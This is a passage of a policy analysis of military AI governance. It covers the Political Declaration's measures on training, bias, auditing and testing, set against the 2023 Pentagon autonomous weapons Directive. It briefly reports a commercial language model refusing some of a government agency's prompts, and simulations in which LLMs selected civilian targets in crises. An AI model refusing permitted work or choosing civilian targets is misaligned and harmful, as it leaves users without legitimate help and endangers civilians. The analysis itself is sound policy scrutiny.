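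Officers have often wrongly thought that the Directive requires a "human in the loop" who selects each target. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* quotes a colonel responsible for counter-drone requirements, who said in 2021 that Pentagon policy required a human in the decision to fire. In fact, the policy allowed the kind of autonomous defenses he worked on and exempted them from the senior review.

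Horowitz would stop describing autonomous weapons in terms of humans "in" or "out of" the loop, because this implies continuous supervision that even existing conventional weapons do not have. It also blurs the difference between tactical decisions, where a person may or may not approve each shot, and operational ones, where someone always authorizes the mission and is accountable for it.

Campaigners against autonomous weapons use the phrase "meaningful human control." Human Rights Watch prefers "control" because it covers both the mental judgment and the physical act needed to prevent harm, and wants a treaty to ban weapons that select and engage targets without such control. The United States has consistently opposed the phrase. Horowitz says it does so because the phrase implies a level of supervision that many existing precision-guided weapons do not meet, let alone unguided ones.

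The choice between "judgment" and "control" matters most after launch. Horowitz imagines an air-to-air missile that uses image recognition to find its target and operates without communications, so nobody can overrule it. He still sees this as human judgment because a commander authorized the use of force and an operator fired the missile, as with today's radar-guided missiles. The comparison is fair for a missile with a short flight and few aircraft in front of it. It is weaker for another of his examples, a robotic aircraft sent into an active war zone with orders to shoot down enemy bombers, because the longer that aircraft flies, the less its commander's decision can reflect what it encounters.

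### What makes a level of judgment "appropriate"

In a 2018 paper submitted to the UN talks, the US government called "appropriate" a flexible term. It said the right level of judgment could differ across weapon systems, domains and types of warfare, operational contexts, and even functions of the same weapon.

As a rule of thumb, Horowitz writes, the "cleaner" the battlefield, the easier it is to use an autonomous weapon without weakening human accountability. Software can recognize enemy ships and planes more easily than it can tell whether a person is a combatant. The Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that the US Navy has deployed since 1980, works in a fairly clean setting. A sailor normally controls it directly but can switch it to automatic when more missiles arrive than a person can track. Human judgment then consists of the commander's authorization and the sailor's decision to switch modes.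 An autonomous tank would meet far more varied targets and surroundings, so Horowitz expects it to need much more human oversight and narrower missions, unless AI improves substantially.

These factors are sensible, but they don't settle individual cases. For example, a commander who wants to release 50 drones over a town can't use them to work out how often a person should check the results. Human Rights Watch complains that neither version of the Directive makes clear what level of human judgment is appropriate or who will determine it. The complaint about who decides is only partly right, because the officials who conduct the senior review decide for weapons that require it. The armed services largely decide for exempt weapons.

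In March 2026, Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* argued that the Pentagon's January memorandum on AI had "apparently removed" the requirement. However, the requirement is part of the Directive, which still appears to be in force. Congress may also reinforce the requirement. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that a Senate defense bill includes a provision on human authority over lethal force.

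How much the Declaration lost by omitting the phrase depends on what the phrase means. If Horowitz is right that it requires only an informed decision to use a weapon, measure G covers much of what it requires. But measure G is about preparing people to make that decision, not ensuring that anyone makes it. A state could train its officers thoroughly and still field a weapon that starts attacks on its own. Only the Declaration's general provisions, such as those on care, lawful use and a human chain of command, would restrict this.

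### Training under measure G

Under measure G, users should understand a system's capabilities and limitations well enough to make "appropriate context-informed judgments" about using it. For example, a commander who knows that an image-recognition program was trained on desert footage should trust it less in a snowy forest. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* reports that in May 2023, while the Declaration was being revised, Assistant Secretary of State Mallory Stewart warned about users who lack "an adequate understanding" of a system's contexts and limitations.

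The Department of Defense has more detailed training rules in the 2023 Directive, though only for weapons:

| Subject | Measure G | 2023 Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | All military AI | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons |
| People | Those who use AI or approve its use | Operators and commanders |
| Content | Capabilities, limitations and automation bias | Functioning, capabilities and limitations in realistic conditions, including enemy action |
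| Proof of training | None | The armed services certify operators' training |
| Keeping training current | No rule | Periodic review of training, tactics and doctrine |
| Interfaces | No rule | Readily understandable to trained operators, with clear feedback on the system's status |

Certification produces a record that an inspector can check. Measure G does not define "sufficiently understand", so a state could count a one-hour slideshow as training. Periodic review matters because software changes. A course that describes last year's model may teach operators to watch for errors that engineers have fixed and leave them unaware of new ones.

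Training can't make up for a confusing screen, so the rule on interfaces requires, for example, that the controls show which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will perform by itself. None of the Declaration's measures mentions interfaces, though a state could treat a readable display as part of appropriate care.

Measure G sets a higher standard than the Directive for the people who approve the use of AI. The Directive requires training to help commanders understand a weapon's autonomy, but requires certification only for operators. Measure G sets the same standard for users and approvers, whom Steene and Jenks describe as "operators and/or commanders". This matters because a general may authorize a program for an entire headquarters without using it.

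The wording is less clear about an officer who approves strikes recommended by software that other people operate. She approves an attack, not the use of AI, and may see only a printed summary. It makes sense to count her as a user, because she relies on the software's output and may be the last person able to reject it. But a state could claim that the training requirement covers the analyst who runs the program and not the officer.

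### Automation bias and the Patriot shootdowns

The February 2023 version called for training but did not mention automation bias. Depp sees the later addition of automation bias as a sign of a stronger focus on effective human-machine teams. Psychologists distinguish errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which a person misses something because the machine did not flag it. Following a recommendation to bomb an ambulance that the software has labeled a troop carrier would be an error of commission.

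The best-known military case is the Patriot, an American air and missile defense system. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists it among the weapons that can, under defined conditions, select and engage targets without a human pulling the trigger for each shot. Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 23 March, one hit a British Tornado returning to Kuwait and killed both crew members. The Patriot's software had classified the plane as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. On 2 April, after the system misidentified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, Patriots destroyed the plane and killed its pilot.

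A British military inquiry into the Tornado's loss found several causes. The criteria for recognizing anti-radiation missiles were too broad, the battery lacked links that would have given it a fuller picture of the airspace, and the aircraft's identification signal had probably failed. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the plane as its flight path changed.

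The inquiry considered the crew fully trained, but their training had focused on generic threats rather than those specific to Iraq, and had not concentrated on spotting false alarms. Patriot crews learned to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. A course like that could meet much of measure G on paper while encouraging the overreliance on the system that the measure is supposed to prevent.

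In the second case, the crew may not have understood what the system was about to do. According to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None*, an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready, but the system was in automatic mode and fired. The Directive addresses this kind of mistake with its rule that controls should show which actions the system will perform.

In 2005, the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance. It described the system's operation as largely automatic, a design suited to heavy missile attacks. Iraq fired few missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so even a very low error rate could produce a fatal mistake. The board recommended involving operators more, which would require changes to software, displays and training.

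Relying too little on a machine can also cause deaths. In 1988, the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board, believing that it was descending to attack them. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly recorded that the plane was climbing. Training crews only to distrust computers would not have helped. Measure G allows for better training, because understanding a system's capabilities includes knowing when to rely on it.

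### Whether understanding a system reduces over-trust

Steene and Jenks assert, without citing evidence, that sufficient understanding of a system "will also mitigate the risk" of automation bias. Experiments give the idea some support, but the effect depends on what people understand and how they learned it.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested a related idea in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile. After giving an initial answer, some saw a recommendation from a human or an AI and could change their answer. The researchers compared these decisions with participants' background in AI, including their knowledge and experience.

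People with the least background in AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect leveled off among those with the most knowledge. A short introductory course could therefore increase automation bias by giving soldiers enough familiarity to trust AI but not enough to doubt it.

That inference needs caution, though, because the researchers measured participants' knowledge instead of randomly assigning some of them to a course, so people who knew more may have differed in other ways. The participants were also members of the public answering a survey, with no lives at stake. And the researchers measured general knowledge of AI, rather than the knowledge of a particular system's weaknesses that measure G calls for.

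A 2025 trial came closer to testing trained professionals. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. All worked through six written cases with advice from a chatbot. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. That group's diagnostic reasoning scores were about 14 percentage points lower than the other group's.

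The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course reduced over-trust. Part of the gap may also come from losing good advice rather than from being misled by bad advice. Still, the gap suggests that even a substantial course isn't enough to protect people from a machine's errors.

Experiencing failures may work better than having them explained. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, had 24 people run a simulated spacecraft life-support system with software that diagnosed faults. Those who encountered wrong diagnoses during training later checked the software's advice more thoroughly than the others, but this did not remove the risk completely. The sample was small, but the result fits the Patriot case, in which crews had too little practice with false alarms.

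Time pressure is a further problem that training may not solve. For *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2025), Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the share of tumor cells in images, first alone and then with AI advice. The advice improved their performance overall, but in 7% of cases they abandoned a correct assessment because of wrong advice. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, though it appeared to make the experts rely more on the wrong advice.

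The 7% figure should not be applied to targeting, where the images, stakes and users all differ, but the method could be adapted more easily. During exercises, a military could insert known errors into its software's recommendations and count how many its officers accept. That would give an endorsing state direct evidence of whether its training mitigates automation bias, which attendance records can't provide.

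## Unintended bias and auditable development

Training can help officers catch a program's errors, but many errors come from the data and methods that engineers chose earlier. Measure D of the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* asks states to take "proactive steps to minimize unintended bias" in military AI. Measure F asks them to make sure their own defense personnel can understand and audit how developers built the AI. Measure D depends on measure F because bias is hard to see in a finished program unless someone can check how engineers trained and tested it.

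### Two meanings of bias

In statistics, bias is error that is consistently in one direction. A program that always overestimates the length of a convoy by 10% is biased in this sense, though it treats nobody unfairly. In the social sense, bias is unfair treatment of a group. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025), a review of the concept, distinguishes "error biases", where a model departs from the reality it represents, from "inequality biases", where a system treats groups differently. It adds that unequal treatment is not always unfair, since group membership is sometimes relevant to the task.

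The Declaration does not define bias. According to SIPRI's *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, states debating military AI raise concerns only about unfair bias. But the word "unintended" in measure D makes more sense if bias is a neutral term. If all bias were unfair, the measure would imply that deliberate unfairness is acceptable. SIPRI's example of a justified bias is a weapon programmed to attack one type of enemy tank.

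Steene and Jenks explain "unintended" with an example from personnel management. A military might build a tool to screen people for promotion and deliberately weight it toward a field such as air defense, or toward people with language skills or technical certificates, which would make the bias intentional. They list race, color, national origin, religion, and sex or gender among possible unintended biases.

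An intended bias can also produce an unintended one. If men hold most of the technical certificates, a tool that rewards certificates will tend to promote fewer women, even if it has no data on anyone's sex. Measure D should cover that side effect. But a ministry that learns of the effect and keeps the weighting could argue that the bias is now intended, which would put it outside the measure.

The same wording leaves out deliberate discrimination. If a state programs its targeting software to treat every young man from one ethnic group as a suspect, the bias is intended, so measure D does not apply and critics would have to rely on international law and measure B.

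Steene and Jenks say the drafters chose "minimize" over "eliminate" because nobody can remove unintended bias completely, and SIPRI agrees. But "minimize" could mean reducing bias as far as technically possible or only as far as reasonable. For weapon failures, the 2023 Directive defines minimizing as reaching "acceptable levels", but the Declaration has no such definition. Measure D also calls only for "steps", so a state could take several without reducing bias.

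### Equal accuracy, unequal errors

Suppose a program scans drone video and flags vehicles it classifies as military. Engineers test it on 1,000 vehicles in the north of a country and 1,000 in the south, where many farmers drive old flatbeds that look like army trucks. Each group has 100 military vehicles and 900 civilian ones.

| Result | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles correctly flagged | 60 of 100 | 95 of 100 |
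| Civilian vehicles wrongly flagged | 10 of 900 | 45 of 900 |
| Total errors | 50 | 50 |
| Overall accuracy | 95% | 95% |
| False-alarm rate | 1.1% | 5% |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 14% | 32% |

The program wrongly flags civilians in the south four and a half times as often as in the north, but a report that gave only the overall accuracy would show no difference between the regions. A commander worried about missed targets would be more concerned about the north, where the program misses 40 military vehicles, compared with five in the south. Engineers could make the program more cautious in the south, but it would then miss more military vehicles there, so someone has to decide how many misses are acceptable in exchange for fewer false alarms.

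Equal false-alarm rates would not settle whether a program is biased, because its flags could still be wrong far more often in some places than in others. For example, a program might flag 90% of military vehicles and 5% of civilian ones everywhere. In a border zone where half of 1,000 vehicles are military, it makes 450 correct flags and 25 wrong ones, so about 5% of its flags are wrong. In a farming district where only 20 of 1,000 vehicles are military, it makes 18 correct flags and 49 wrong ones, so 73% are wrong. An officer who learned to trust the program at the border would be badly misled in the farming district.

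Measure D does not name a metric, set a threshold or identify which groups to compare. *A Critical Review of Predominant Bias in Neural Networks* (2025) lists seven criteria that researchers have used to measure uneven performance, including accuracy, error rate and false positive rate, and a state could report whichever makes its software look fairest.

Other policies on military AI are just as vague. Goussac and Boulanin's *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveys the main national and international documents, including the Declaration, and finds that they do not specify the kinds of bias they cover. It recommends that states publish what they expect of suppliers, including acceptable error rates and testing protocols. A published limit on false alarms for each region would give measure D a standard that software could pass or fail.

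Choosing which groups to compare matters as much as choosing the metric. Steene and Jenks's list closely matches the one in American employment discrimination law, so it suits promotion software. SIPRI adds age, disability, language, culture and economic class, all of which can affect how people look or behave in surveillance data. Even that longer list would not lead engineers to compare northern and southern drivers, because the relevant difference between them is the kind of truck they own.

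### How bias gets into military AI

*Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI* (Bruun and Bo 2025), a summary of the SIPRI report, describes two ways bias could harm civilians. Software may misidentify them as threats. For example, developers might treat prepaid phone cards as a sign of an enemy fighter in a place where migrant workers commonly use them, or train a system to classify groups of armed men as targets where men carry rifles to hunt or celebrate. Software may also fail to detect civilians. If the training images include few people in wheelchairs, a program that estimates how many civilians are near a target may not count them. These examples are hypothetical, but experiments have shown how training data can produce such errors.

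*How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) tested software that identifies vehicles in radar images. On a standard set of ten military vehicles, a modern network was right 99% of the time. Shaya then blanked out the middle of every image, removing the vehicle, and trained the network on the strip of ground around the edge. It still named the correct vehicle 73% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. The network could learn which patch of ground went with which vehicle because the training and test images shared backgrounds.

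That shortcut fails when the surroundings change. On a newer set of 40 civilian vehicle types, a network trained on two simple scenes scored 97% on other images from those scenes but only 23% in three cluttered scenes it had never seen. Accuracy in the new scenes rose to 31% when Shaya hid the background, so the background had been causing some of the errors.

Another of Shaya's experiments comes closer to unequal treatment. The training images showed all but a few vehicle types from the angle used in the test. When the nearest training angle for those few was 45 degrees away, the network recognized them only 9% of the time, compared with 22% when it had no images of any type from the test angle. It mostly mistook them for types better covered in the training data. A military image library with many army trucks and few local farm trucks could similarly lead a network to mistake farm trucks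 for army trucks. Shaya did not test that mix, since all the vehicles in this experiment were civilian.

Findings like these show that addressing bias is part of making a system accurate. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) links the Pentagon's "equitable" principle to reliability because unnoticed bias in training data can lead to wrong results.

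Bias can also develop after a system enters service. SIPRI notes that the share of people with disabilities can rise from about 16% in peacetime to up to 30% in a conflict, so software trained on pre-war data may increasingly overlook civilians. A system that learns from its users' choices can pick up their preferences. Measure D is not limited to development, so proactive steps should include checking for bias again while forces are using a system.

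The usual remedy for bias is training data that better represents the places where forces will use the software and the people who live there. But collecting it can involve more surveillance of the local population, which reduces their privacy. Bruun and Bo argue that reducing bias may still be a legal duty, because humanitarian law requires constant care to spare civilians. If they are right, states must already address bias in targeting software whether or not they endorse the Declaration, though lawyers have yet to work out which specific steps the law requires.

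### Four things to audit

Measure F lists four things that should be "transparent to and auditable by" a state's relevant defense personnel. The Declaration does not define them, but for a program that searches drone video they would plausibly include:

- methodologies: how engineers trained the program and measured its performance
- data sources: which flights the images came from and who labelled them
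- design procedures: how the team chose between designs and who approved changes
- documentation: the written record of this work

The February 2023 version, as Inside Unmanned Systems reproduced it, called for all four to be "auditable" without saying by whom, which could have included a parliamentary committee or an ally. The final text adds "transparent to" but limits both terms to the state's own defense personnel. Steene and Jenks confirm that the measure is not meant to require access for anyone outside "a given State's defense establishment". It therefore gives no role to parliaments, courts, allies or the public, although a state may choose to show them the records.

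### The missing word "explainable"

The Department of Defense's 2023 Directive sets a broader requirement for weapons, which must be designed with technologies and data sources that are "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". Measure F has no equivalent of "explainable". It also leaves out "technologies", so its four items cover how developers built a system but do not expressly cover the system itself.

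An audit can establish that engineers trained a program on 40,000 images, tested it on 5,000 others and approved the third version, whereas an explanation would show why the program flagged a particular truck. In Shaya's experiment, an auditor could have found complete records and a genuine score of 99% without realizing that the network was relying on the ground around the vehicles. A careful auditor might have noticed that the training and test images shared backgrounds, but it took an experiment on the network to show how much that mattered.

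Steene and Jenks do not explain why the Declaration omits explainability. The drafters knew the idea, since it appears in both the Directive and NATO's principles. They may have thought it unrealistic to expect of all military AI. SIPRI reports that some technical experts consider it impossible to audit and interpret machine-learning systems well enough, so a commitment to explainable AI could have ruled out much of what militaries want to buy. The Directive can include the idea more easily because it covers only weapons and asks for "appropriate" features, in line with the possible consequences of an unintended engagement. It also doesn't define how good an explanation has to be.

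Without the word, a state could meet measure F with complete files and still be unable to explain why its software recommended bombing a particular building. The training in measure G helps somewhat, because users must understand a system's limitations, but an officer can know that a program often makes mistakes at dusk without knowing why it made a particular mistake.

### What an audit needs

Suppose an aircraft destroys a farm truck that targeting software had flagged as military. An auditor would first need version records, which show which model was running that day and what had changed since the previous one. The auditor would then check data provenance, meaning where each training image came from, when it was collected and who labelled it, to see whether the training images included local farm trucks. Test logs would show whether engineers had tested the model on such trucks and how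 often it was wrong.

The records have to be detailed enough to answer these questions. If the test log contains only an overall accuracy figure, nobody can work out the false-alarm rate for southern farmers. Engineers need to record each test vehicle's location and type during the test, because they may not be able to reconstruct this later. In practice, a state has to think about measure D's groups before it can produce useful records for measure F.

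Measure F covers only development, so it does not call for logs of how forces use a system. An auditor investigating the farm truck would also want to know what the operator saw on the screen and whether anyone checked the recommendation. Experts consulted by SIPRI think operators should also see some development records, including what the training data represented, how people labelled it and how the system performed in tests.

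### Models bought from companies

Audits are much harder when a military buys its AI. Suppliers may withhold their data and methods from auditors as trade secrets, a problem that already hinders legal reviews, and the product may be built on another company's model. Some government representatives told SIPRI that they would never buy a system without access to its training data, but it is unclear how many states share that view.

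Large language models are especially hard to audit. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) lists American projects that use or probably use such models to support military decisions. One is Defense Llama, which Scale AI adapted from Meta's Llama 3 for tasks such as strategic planning. Pentagon auditors could ask Scale AI for the data it added, but Meta released Llama 3 without publishing its training data. The Pentagon also signed contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI in 2025.

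Read literally, measure F rules out a model whose training data the state's defense personnel cannot examine. Much of the Pentagon's most advanced AI would therefore violate the measure unless the companies that trained the models gave it confidential access to the data. A state could avoid this by arguing that the "military AI capability" is the complete system its contractors assembled, and that auditors need records only of that assembly. The audit would then not cover the largest source of possible bias.

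Updates also make models harder to audit. Goussac and Boulanin describe "AI as a service", in which the supplier keeps changing the model, usually through a cloud platform. An auditor who approves a model in March may find a different one running in April, so the contract has to require the supplier to keep old versions and report changes.

Testing can partly make up for missing records. Drinkall ran GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1, all since overtaken by newer models, through 90 simulated crises. Llama selected an average of 3.47 civilian targets per simulation and Gemini 0.90. Drinkall concludes that choosing a model means choosing a level of legal and moral risk. A ministry could compare models this way without seeing any training data. But such tests cover only the situations that testers think of, and they don't identify which data or design choice caused the difference. They can therefore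 usefully supplement the audit in measure F but can't replace it.

Goussac and Boulanin want states to remain able to test suppliers' claims independently, using their own experts or trusted outside evaluators. In November 2025, Britain's defense ministry started a pilot called the AI Model Arena to compare models against its own benchmarks for performance, reliability, robustness and security. A state has the most leverage before it signs a contract, when it can still make access to records a condition of the sale. The Pentagon's Responsible AI Pathway called for standard contract language on independent testing and performance monitoring. Goussac and Boulanin find it unclear how the department will apply its guidance while trying to buy AI faster, as its January 2026 memorandum requires.

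Smaller states have less bargaining power. Arguello, in *International Cooperation and Capacity-Building as Practical Risk Reduction*, warns that states can become dependent on foreign suppliers when they buy AI, and offers five governance questions to ask before signing a contract. A buyer that relies on the seller's government to audit a system falls short of measure F, because the buyer's own personnel should do the auditing. Yet no seller has promised to help buyers do this. The February 2023 version proposed that states discuss how to apply the practices to their exports of military AI, but the final text does not mention exports.

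### Why audits stay inside the ministry

Development records can show an enemy how to fool a system, which is a sound security reason to limit who can see them. An adversary who knew that a program had few training images from steep angles, or relied on familiar backgrounds, could move or disguise its vehicles accordingly. The Directive lists enemy infiltration of the supply chain among the causes of weapon failure and requires protection against tampering. Each person given access to the files increases the risk of a leak. The records may also contain surveillance of private individuals, which is a reason not to publish them even when the military risk is small.

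The argument for outside scrutiny is that defense personnel would otherwise be checking their own institution's work. An auditor whose superiors want a system in service quickly may hesitate to delay it over a bias that affects foreign farmers. The people most likely to suffer from bias, whether civilians in a war zone or soldiers passed over for promotion, cannot see the evidence. Allies also have an interest in this scrutiny because their troops may act on the software's recommendations in a joint operation.

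A state can address much of the security concern and still allow some outside audits, for example by giving a parliamentary committee or national audit office access to secret records and letting it publish general conclusions. GAO, the congressional watchdog, reviewed ten Pentagon AI projects from outside the defense establishment, and its published findings would do little to help an enemy fool a particular system. Measure F does not call for endorsing states to allow a similar review.

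## Defined uses, testing and assurance

Under measure H, every military AI capability should have "explicit, well-defined uses" and be designed and built to fulfill them. Under measure I, states should subject its safety, security and effectiveness to "appropriate and rigorous testing and assurance" within those uses and throughout its life. Testing is needed because development records can all be in order without showing how well a program works.

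### Why the use comes before the test

Testers need to know what a system is for before they can choose which situations to test and decide what counts as a failure. Suppose a ministry describes its drone-video program as "support for intelligence analysis". A tester could run it on 10,000 images without learning whether it is good enough, because nobody has decided whether it should find trucks or people, by day or by night, or how many misses are tolerable. If the ministry instead writes that the program flags trucks on paved roads, in daylight video from one model of drone, for an analyst to check, the tester knows what footage to collect, who should use the program in the test and which mistakes to count.

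Steene and Jenks give a second, design-related reason for defining uses. They argue that the more vaguely a use is defined, the more likely a system is to have functions or produce results that nobody intended.

Measure H doesn't specify how narrow a use has to be. "Explicit" implies that somebody states the use, though not necessarily in writing, and the Declaration has no test for "well-defined". It also doesn't name anyone to approve a use or a change of use.

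Neither measure requires forces to keep to the defined uses, which is a larger gap. Measure I confines the testing to those uses, but a state that tested its program on roads and then used it to search a refugee camp could claim to have followed both measures. Critics would have to argue that the operators failed to take appropriate care under measure E. For weapons, the Department of Defense closes this gap in the Directive by requiring commanders to use each weapon in a way consistent with its design and testing.

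### Verification, validation and two stages of testing

Verification checks whether a system meets its specification, while validation checks whether it does the job its users need done. If the specification for the road program requires it to find 90% of trucks in clear daylight video and it finds 93%, the program passes verification. But if the analysts do most of their searching at dusk, it fails validation, because the specification covers only clear daylight.

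Engineers carry out developmental testing while they are still building the system, running it in laboratories and simulators and on test ranges to find faults and measure progress. Operational testing comes later, when ordinary troops use a nearly finished system in conditions as close to combat as testers can arrange. A system that works well for its designers may perform badly with tired troops and a weak data link.

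Assurance is broader than testing. It means the evidence and argument that justify confidence that a system will behave as required in its intended use. For the road program, the evidence might include test results, records of the training images, a setting that disables the program after sunset and a plan for monitoring its errors. The argument gives the reasons for judging the risk acceptable on this evidence and identifies where the evidence is thin. Neither the Declaration nor the Directive defines assurance, although under the Directive testing, training and doctrine together are meant to provide "sufficient confidence" in a weapon.

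### Measure I and the Directive's testing rules

Section 3 of the 2023 Directive contains the Pentagon's testing rules for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. They apply however the Pentagon buys the weapon.

| Subject | Measure I | Directive, section 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | All military AI | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, with or without AI |
| Conditions | "Within their well-defined uses" | Realistic operational environments |
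| Enemy action | No mention | "Adaptive adversaries" |
| Surprises | No mention | Analysis of "unanticipated emergent behavior" |
| Cyberattack | "Security" | Repeated cyber testing |
| Correction of faults | No mention | Tests that engineers can rapidly reprogram the algorithms on new data |
| After fielding | Testing and assurance across the life cycle | Data collection, and monitoring for changes that call for more tests |
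| Changed systems | Check on self-learning or continuously updating systems, "through processes such as monitoring" | Appropriate retesting after any change |

Measure I's biggest omission is that it doesn't mention the enemy. An adversary can watch how a weapon behaves and adapt, for example by moving its trucks at night or painting them like ambulances. A state could leave such tactics out of its tests and still argue that it had tested rigorously within the defined use, unless the definition mentioned an opponent.

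Measure I doesn't require testing under realistic conditions either. A state could test targeting software entirely on archived images, with rested analysts and no time limit. "Rigorous" should rule this out for anything that helps to kill people, and Steene and Jenks say testing should be stricter where failures would be worse. But a state could read "rigorous" as careful laboratory work without contradicting the text.

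Emergent behavior arises from interactions among a system's parts, or among several systems, without anyone having designed it. Suppose engineers program each of 50 drones to search wherever the others aren't. Each drone may work perfectly when tested alone, but together they may spread out until some are searching outside the area their commander intended. Nobody can write a test for a behavior they haven't thought of, which is presumably why the Directive calls for "analysis" of emergent behavior during testing instead of a pass mark.

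### Safety features that must not be "degraded"

The second sentence of measure I covers AI that keeps learning or updating after it enters service. States should make sure that its "critical safety features have not been degraded". Section 3 of the Directive uses the same words to describe the purpose of retesting a weapon that has changed since its initial operational test.

Measure I takes its purpose from the Directive but is less strict about the method. The Directive requires any further change to go through appropriate verification, validation and testing, while Measure I suggests "processes such as monitoring". If an update to a missile's software disabled the feature that breaks off an attack when the target leaves the permitted area, a retest could reveal the fault in a laboratory. Monitoring might reveal it only after a missile had followed a car into a village.

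The measure also calls for a specific check on safety features in "self-learning or continuously updating" systems. If a supplier sends a new version every six months, a state could say that the system doesn't update continuously and skip this check. The first sentence of measure I still calls for testing across the whole life cycle, so the state would have to test the new version at some point, but not necessarily when it arrives.

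The Directive is more precise about what to look for after a change. Testers must identify any new "operating states", meaning conditions the weapon can be in, such as searching, tracking, attacking or returning. Each new or revised state may need its own tests. If an update lets a weapon go straight from searching to attacking without tracking first, this new sequence may require a new operational test of the whole system.

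This scheme suits conventional software better than neural networks. Retraining can change what a network recognizes as a truck without adding any operating state. Testers would have to catch such a change under the Directive's vaguer instruction to identify "other relevant changes". Lawyers have the same difficulty deciding when a retrained weapon needs another legal review.

### Who does the testing

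Measure I doesn't specify who should test a system or require anyone other than the tester to review the results. The tester could be the company that wrote the software or the officer whose career depends on delivering it.

Under the Directive, the armed services test their own weapons, and the under secretary for research and engineering oversees developmental testing. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office is separate from the services, oversees standards for realistic operational tests and for collecting data after fielding. The director also approves operational test plans for major programs and others chosen for oversight, and evaluates whether weapons under the office's oversight have met the standards.

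This gives the largest programs an evaluator who doesn't need them to succeed. Smaller programs must follow the same rules in section 3 but may have no evaluator from outside the service that wants the weapon. This gap matters for AI because much of it is cheap. A software upgrade that teaches an existing drone to pick its own targets may cost far less than a new aircraft and still be more dangerous.

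### What 300 clean trials can show

Even an honest and independent tester can learn only so much from a limited number of trials. Suppose a program fails with probability p each time, and that each trial is independent of the others. The chance of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, or (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record, statisticians commonly set this chance at 5% and solve for p:

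(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. After 300 trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/300, or 1%. If the true rate were 1%, a program would still pass all 300 trials about 5% of the time.

An error rate of 1% may be fine for a program that sorts invoices, but a program that recommended 1,000 targets at that rate would be expected to get ten of them wrong. Testers would need about 3,000 trials without an error to show a rate below 0.1%, about 123,000 to show a rate below one in 41,000 (the approximate number of coalition sorties in the 2003 Iraq war), and about 3 million to show a rate below one in a million.

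With one failure in 300 trials, the upper bound rises to about 1.6%, and the testers would need about 475 trials with no further failures to bring it back to 1%. If the fault is fixed, the count should start again unless engineers can show that the fix leaves everything else unchanged. The earlier trials tested different software, so their successes should not count toward the new version's record, even if a manager under pressure is tempted to include them.

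The calculation also holds only for conditions like those in the tests. Suppose 290 of the 300 trials were over desert and ten were over snow. The overall bound of 1% applies to that mixture. Ten trials over snow without a failure are compatible with a failure rate there of up to 26%, so a commander in the Arctic who relied on the 1% figure would be making a serious mistake.

Trials can also be less independent than they look. Three hundred frames from one flight may show the same four trucks, which makes them closer to four trials than to 300. The assumption of independence fails completely when an enemy adapts. Once an opponent finds a decoy that fools the software, every vehicle in the next convoy may carry one, and the average failure rate from last year's trials no longer predicts how often the software will fail.

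Simulation makes large numbers of tests practical, since a computer can run 100,000 engagements overnight without destroying a missile. Section 3 directs testers to use modeling and simulation whenever feasible when they recheck changed software. But the results depend on how accurately the simulation represents the real world. If its designers left out smoke, even 100,000 successful runs don't show how the weapon behaves in it.

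Measure I pairs testing with assurance for good reason, since testers can't always run enough trials to rule out a rare and deadly error. In those cases, a state can limit the harm in other ways, for example by keeping the weapon away from towns. The state should include that limit in the definition of the weapon's use and the evidence that it works in the assurance case.

### General-purpose language models

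Measure H's call for explicit, well-defined uses is hard to apply to a large language model. The same model can translate an intercepted message, summarize a supply report, write computer code and suggest a plan of attack. "Assisting military staff" is an explicit use but hardly a well-defined one, since almost any request would fall within it.

The second half of measure H, on designing and engineering a system for its intended functions, raises a different problem because companies train these models to be useful for nearly everything and adapt them to particular customers afterward. Anthropic, for example, supplies the Pentagon with a version called Claude Gov. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version in 2025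 when the model refused some of its prompts. Anthropic then worked with the government and other companies to adapt the model to the agency's work. Defining a use early should prevent this kind of mismatch between a model prepared for the public and a job with unusual needs.

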